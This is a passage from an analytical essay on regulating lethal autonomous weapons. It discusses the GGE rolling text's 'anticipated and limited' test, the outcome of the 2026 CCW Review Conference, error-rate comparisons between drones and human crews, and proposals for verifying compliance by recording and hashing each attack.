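No international body checks these reviews, and the protocol doesn't require states to publish them. Section IV of the December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. It also calls for another review after any modification that significantly changes a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or attacks targets. Retraining the drone's recognition software would almost certainly qualify.

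### Effects that users can anticipate and limit

The rolling text bans weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires, so a weapon fails if its effects either cannot be anticipated or cannot be limited. The ban covers uses, so the same drone could be permitted for one use and prohibited for another.

The case for the curfew mission meets the test fairly well. The commander knows that there will be at most one strike and roughly how likely a mistake is. But suppose it is market day and the area contains 250 civilian vehicles. With the same sensor, the drone would make 2.5 mistakes on average if it flew over all of them. If the vehicles are scattered at random and no tank is there, the chance of a false attack is about 92 per cent. The number of strikes is still limited to one, but the commander can anticipate little about the effects except that the strike will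 probably hit the wrong vehicle. That probability would also be strong grounds for forbidding the mission under the ordinary rules of distinction and precaution.

The text sets no threshold between these cases, so it is unclear whether a 20 per cent chance of a false attack counts as an effect the commander has anticipated. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks by means whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, so the main addition is the word "anticipated". The text ties that word to existing law too, so a state could argue that the prohibition adds nothing new.

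The text's provisions on evidence are weaker than its prohibition. States "should" ensure they understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances, including through testing and realistic simulations. The text sets no required level of confidence and does not mention adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's directive does. A state could simulate 30,000 missions, never check the simulator against reality, and still say it had followed the provision.

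In January 2024 SIPRI asked government advisers, academics, campaigners and ICRC staff to assess two imaginary loitering munitions, one for use against armoured vehicles and the other against people. Bruun (2024) reports in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the participants seemed to agree that people must make targeting decisions, which requires them to be reasonably able to anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. They disagreed about which targets, surroundings and ways of processing data this allows.

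### The November 2026 Review Conference

States did not start negotiating binding rules at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The legal news service Jurist reports that the convention's 128 parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide later whether it should be binding.

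The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports by Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. According to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to one.

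The ICRC regretted the outcome. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, alongside its proposed ban on targeting people. It reasons that an attacker who cannot foresee what a weapon will do can't make the judgements that the law requires. Such a ban puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, which is appropriate because civilians never agreed to the risk. But it is hard to decide how much prediction is sufficient. For example, a radar-seeking munition used over empty desert may pose very little danger to civilians even if no one can predict which radar it will strike.

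Russia and some other states hold that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. They have a point, since indiscriminate attacks are illegal whatever weapon is used, and a fixed limit on time or area would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. But their position depends on each state testing its own weapons honestly and rejecting those that would break the law. If a state keeps its error rates, reviews and waivers secret, other states have no reason to believe it is doing so.

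### Comparing weapons with soldiers

A third view is that an autonomous weapon is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people would. The United States argued in a 2018 paper to the Geneva group that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, and Ronald Arkin made a similar case for the ethical governor. People make terrible mistakes even with good cameras and plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, an American team in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If a machine would make half as many such mistakes, banning it could lead to more deaths.

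An autonomous weapon's error rate is best compared with that of whatever the army would otherwise use, since a frightened soldier at a checkpoint and a drone crew with a lawyer advising them have very different error rates. If the army could have the same drone send its pictures to an operator who catches half its mistakes, whether the weapon outperforms the soldier at the checkpoint is irrelevant. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, even if the weapon outperforms an average soldier.

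A comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers also has to count the right errors. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for instance by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. A drone has the real advantage that it would not do this out of anger, but the survey did not measure how often soldiers mistake a bus for a tank. The unit used to measure errors matters too. Patriot had a very low error rate per aircraft observed, yet a large share of its engagements hit friendly aircraft.

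Suppose investigators find that crews hit the wrong target in 2 per cent of their attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone does better, testers would need about 149 trial attacks without a mistake, on targets as difficult as the crews faced. The 2 per cent is uncertain, and probably too low if nobody investigated many of the strikes. Even a drone that does better per attack can do more harm in total. An army that makes 100 attacks with crews can expect two mistakes, but if drones are so cheap that it makes 1,000 attacks with them, it can expect ten, even if they err in only 1 per cent of attacks.

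Identical weapons also repeat their failures. Suppose an army flies 200 drones a night, and their software always mistakes a model of bus new to the region for a target. If five drones a night each attack one of these buses and the army takes three nights to notice, they will have attacked fifteen. Some human crews would probably recognise the bus, and the first to make the mistake might warn the others by radio. People share errors too, as when two Patriot batteries and their command centre all misidentified the same aircraft. Once engineers find the software fault, one update can correct all 200 drones, which no briefing could do for 200 crews. The comparison with human crews should therefore include the worst night as well as the average one, and how quickly the army would notice a repeated error.

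### How another state could check

If a state promises other states that its drones will make at most one attack and never leave a declared area, those states need some way to check. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered the related problem of verifying a treaty that allows remotely controlled weapons but requires a person to order each attack. They concluded that inspectors could practically never verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

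Even if a foreign inspector accepts a machine-checked proof that a program obeys a limit, the owner could install a different program after the inspector leaves, perhaps within minutes.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. Their scheme works like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator sees and does, including the order to attack.
2. A sealed device with a publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, but reveals nothing about its contents.
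3. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the order. A second one on the weapon records when it fires and receives the code from the console.
4. International inspectors periodically collect the codes, while the state keeps the full records.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its record and check that it matches the code.

The hash proves that nobody changed the record after the device sealed it, but the record could have been false from the start, so the inspectors also have to check the devices and how they are installed.

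Their scheme tests whether a person ordered the attack, so it would not verify a bound on a weapon that attacks without one. But a similar device could seal a record of the weapon's position, the time and the number of releases. Suppose inspectors pick 60 missions at random from several thousand and find that the drone kept within its limits on all of them. By the rule of three, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it broke a limit on fewer than about 5 per cent of missions. That would be useful evidence about past missions, but the drone could behave differently after the next software update.

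Some weapons, such as loitering munitions, would be harder to cover because they destroy their own recorders when they hit the target. They would have to transmit the code before impact, and a jammed link would leave no record. The recorded position is also only as reliable as the navigation signal. To verify a target bound, inspectors would need the pictures behind each attack and somebody to judge what they show, but states may refuse to reveal what their sensors can see.

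Physical limits are easier to inspect because changing them takes work that leaves traces. Gubrud and Altmann note that inspectors could easily verify a complete ban on armed vehicles without crews, since most such vehicles have no room for a person. But the ban would also cover remotely controlled drones, which many states want to keep. A narrower physical limit could replace claim 1 in the assurance case. If the drone had a rack for only one munition, an inspector could confirm the limit by looking. If it carried four, an inspector could not tell by looking whether its release routine was set to one or four.

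Rivals can dispute even a physical limit on a weapon. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials replied that nobody could verify a range by looking at a stationary display, and the treaty ended that August. Range depends on the engine, the fuel and the flight path as well as the size of the missile, so a rival may find it hard to confirm a bound that the weapon's own engineers can derive from simple physics.
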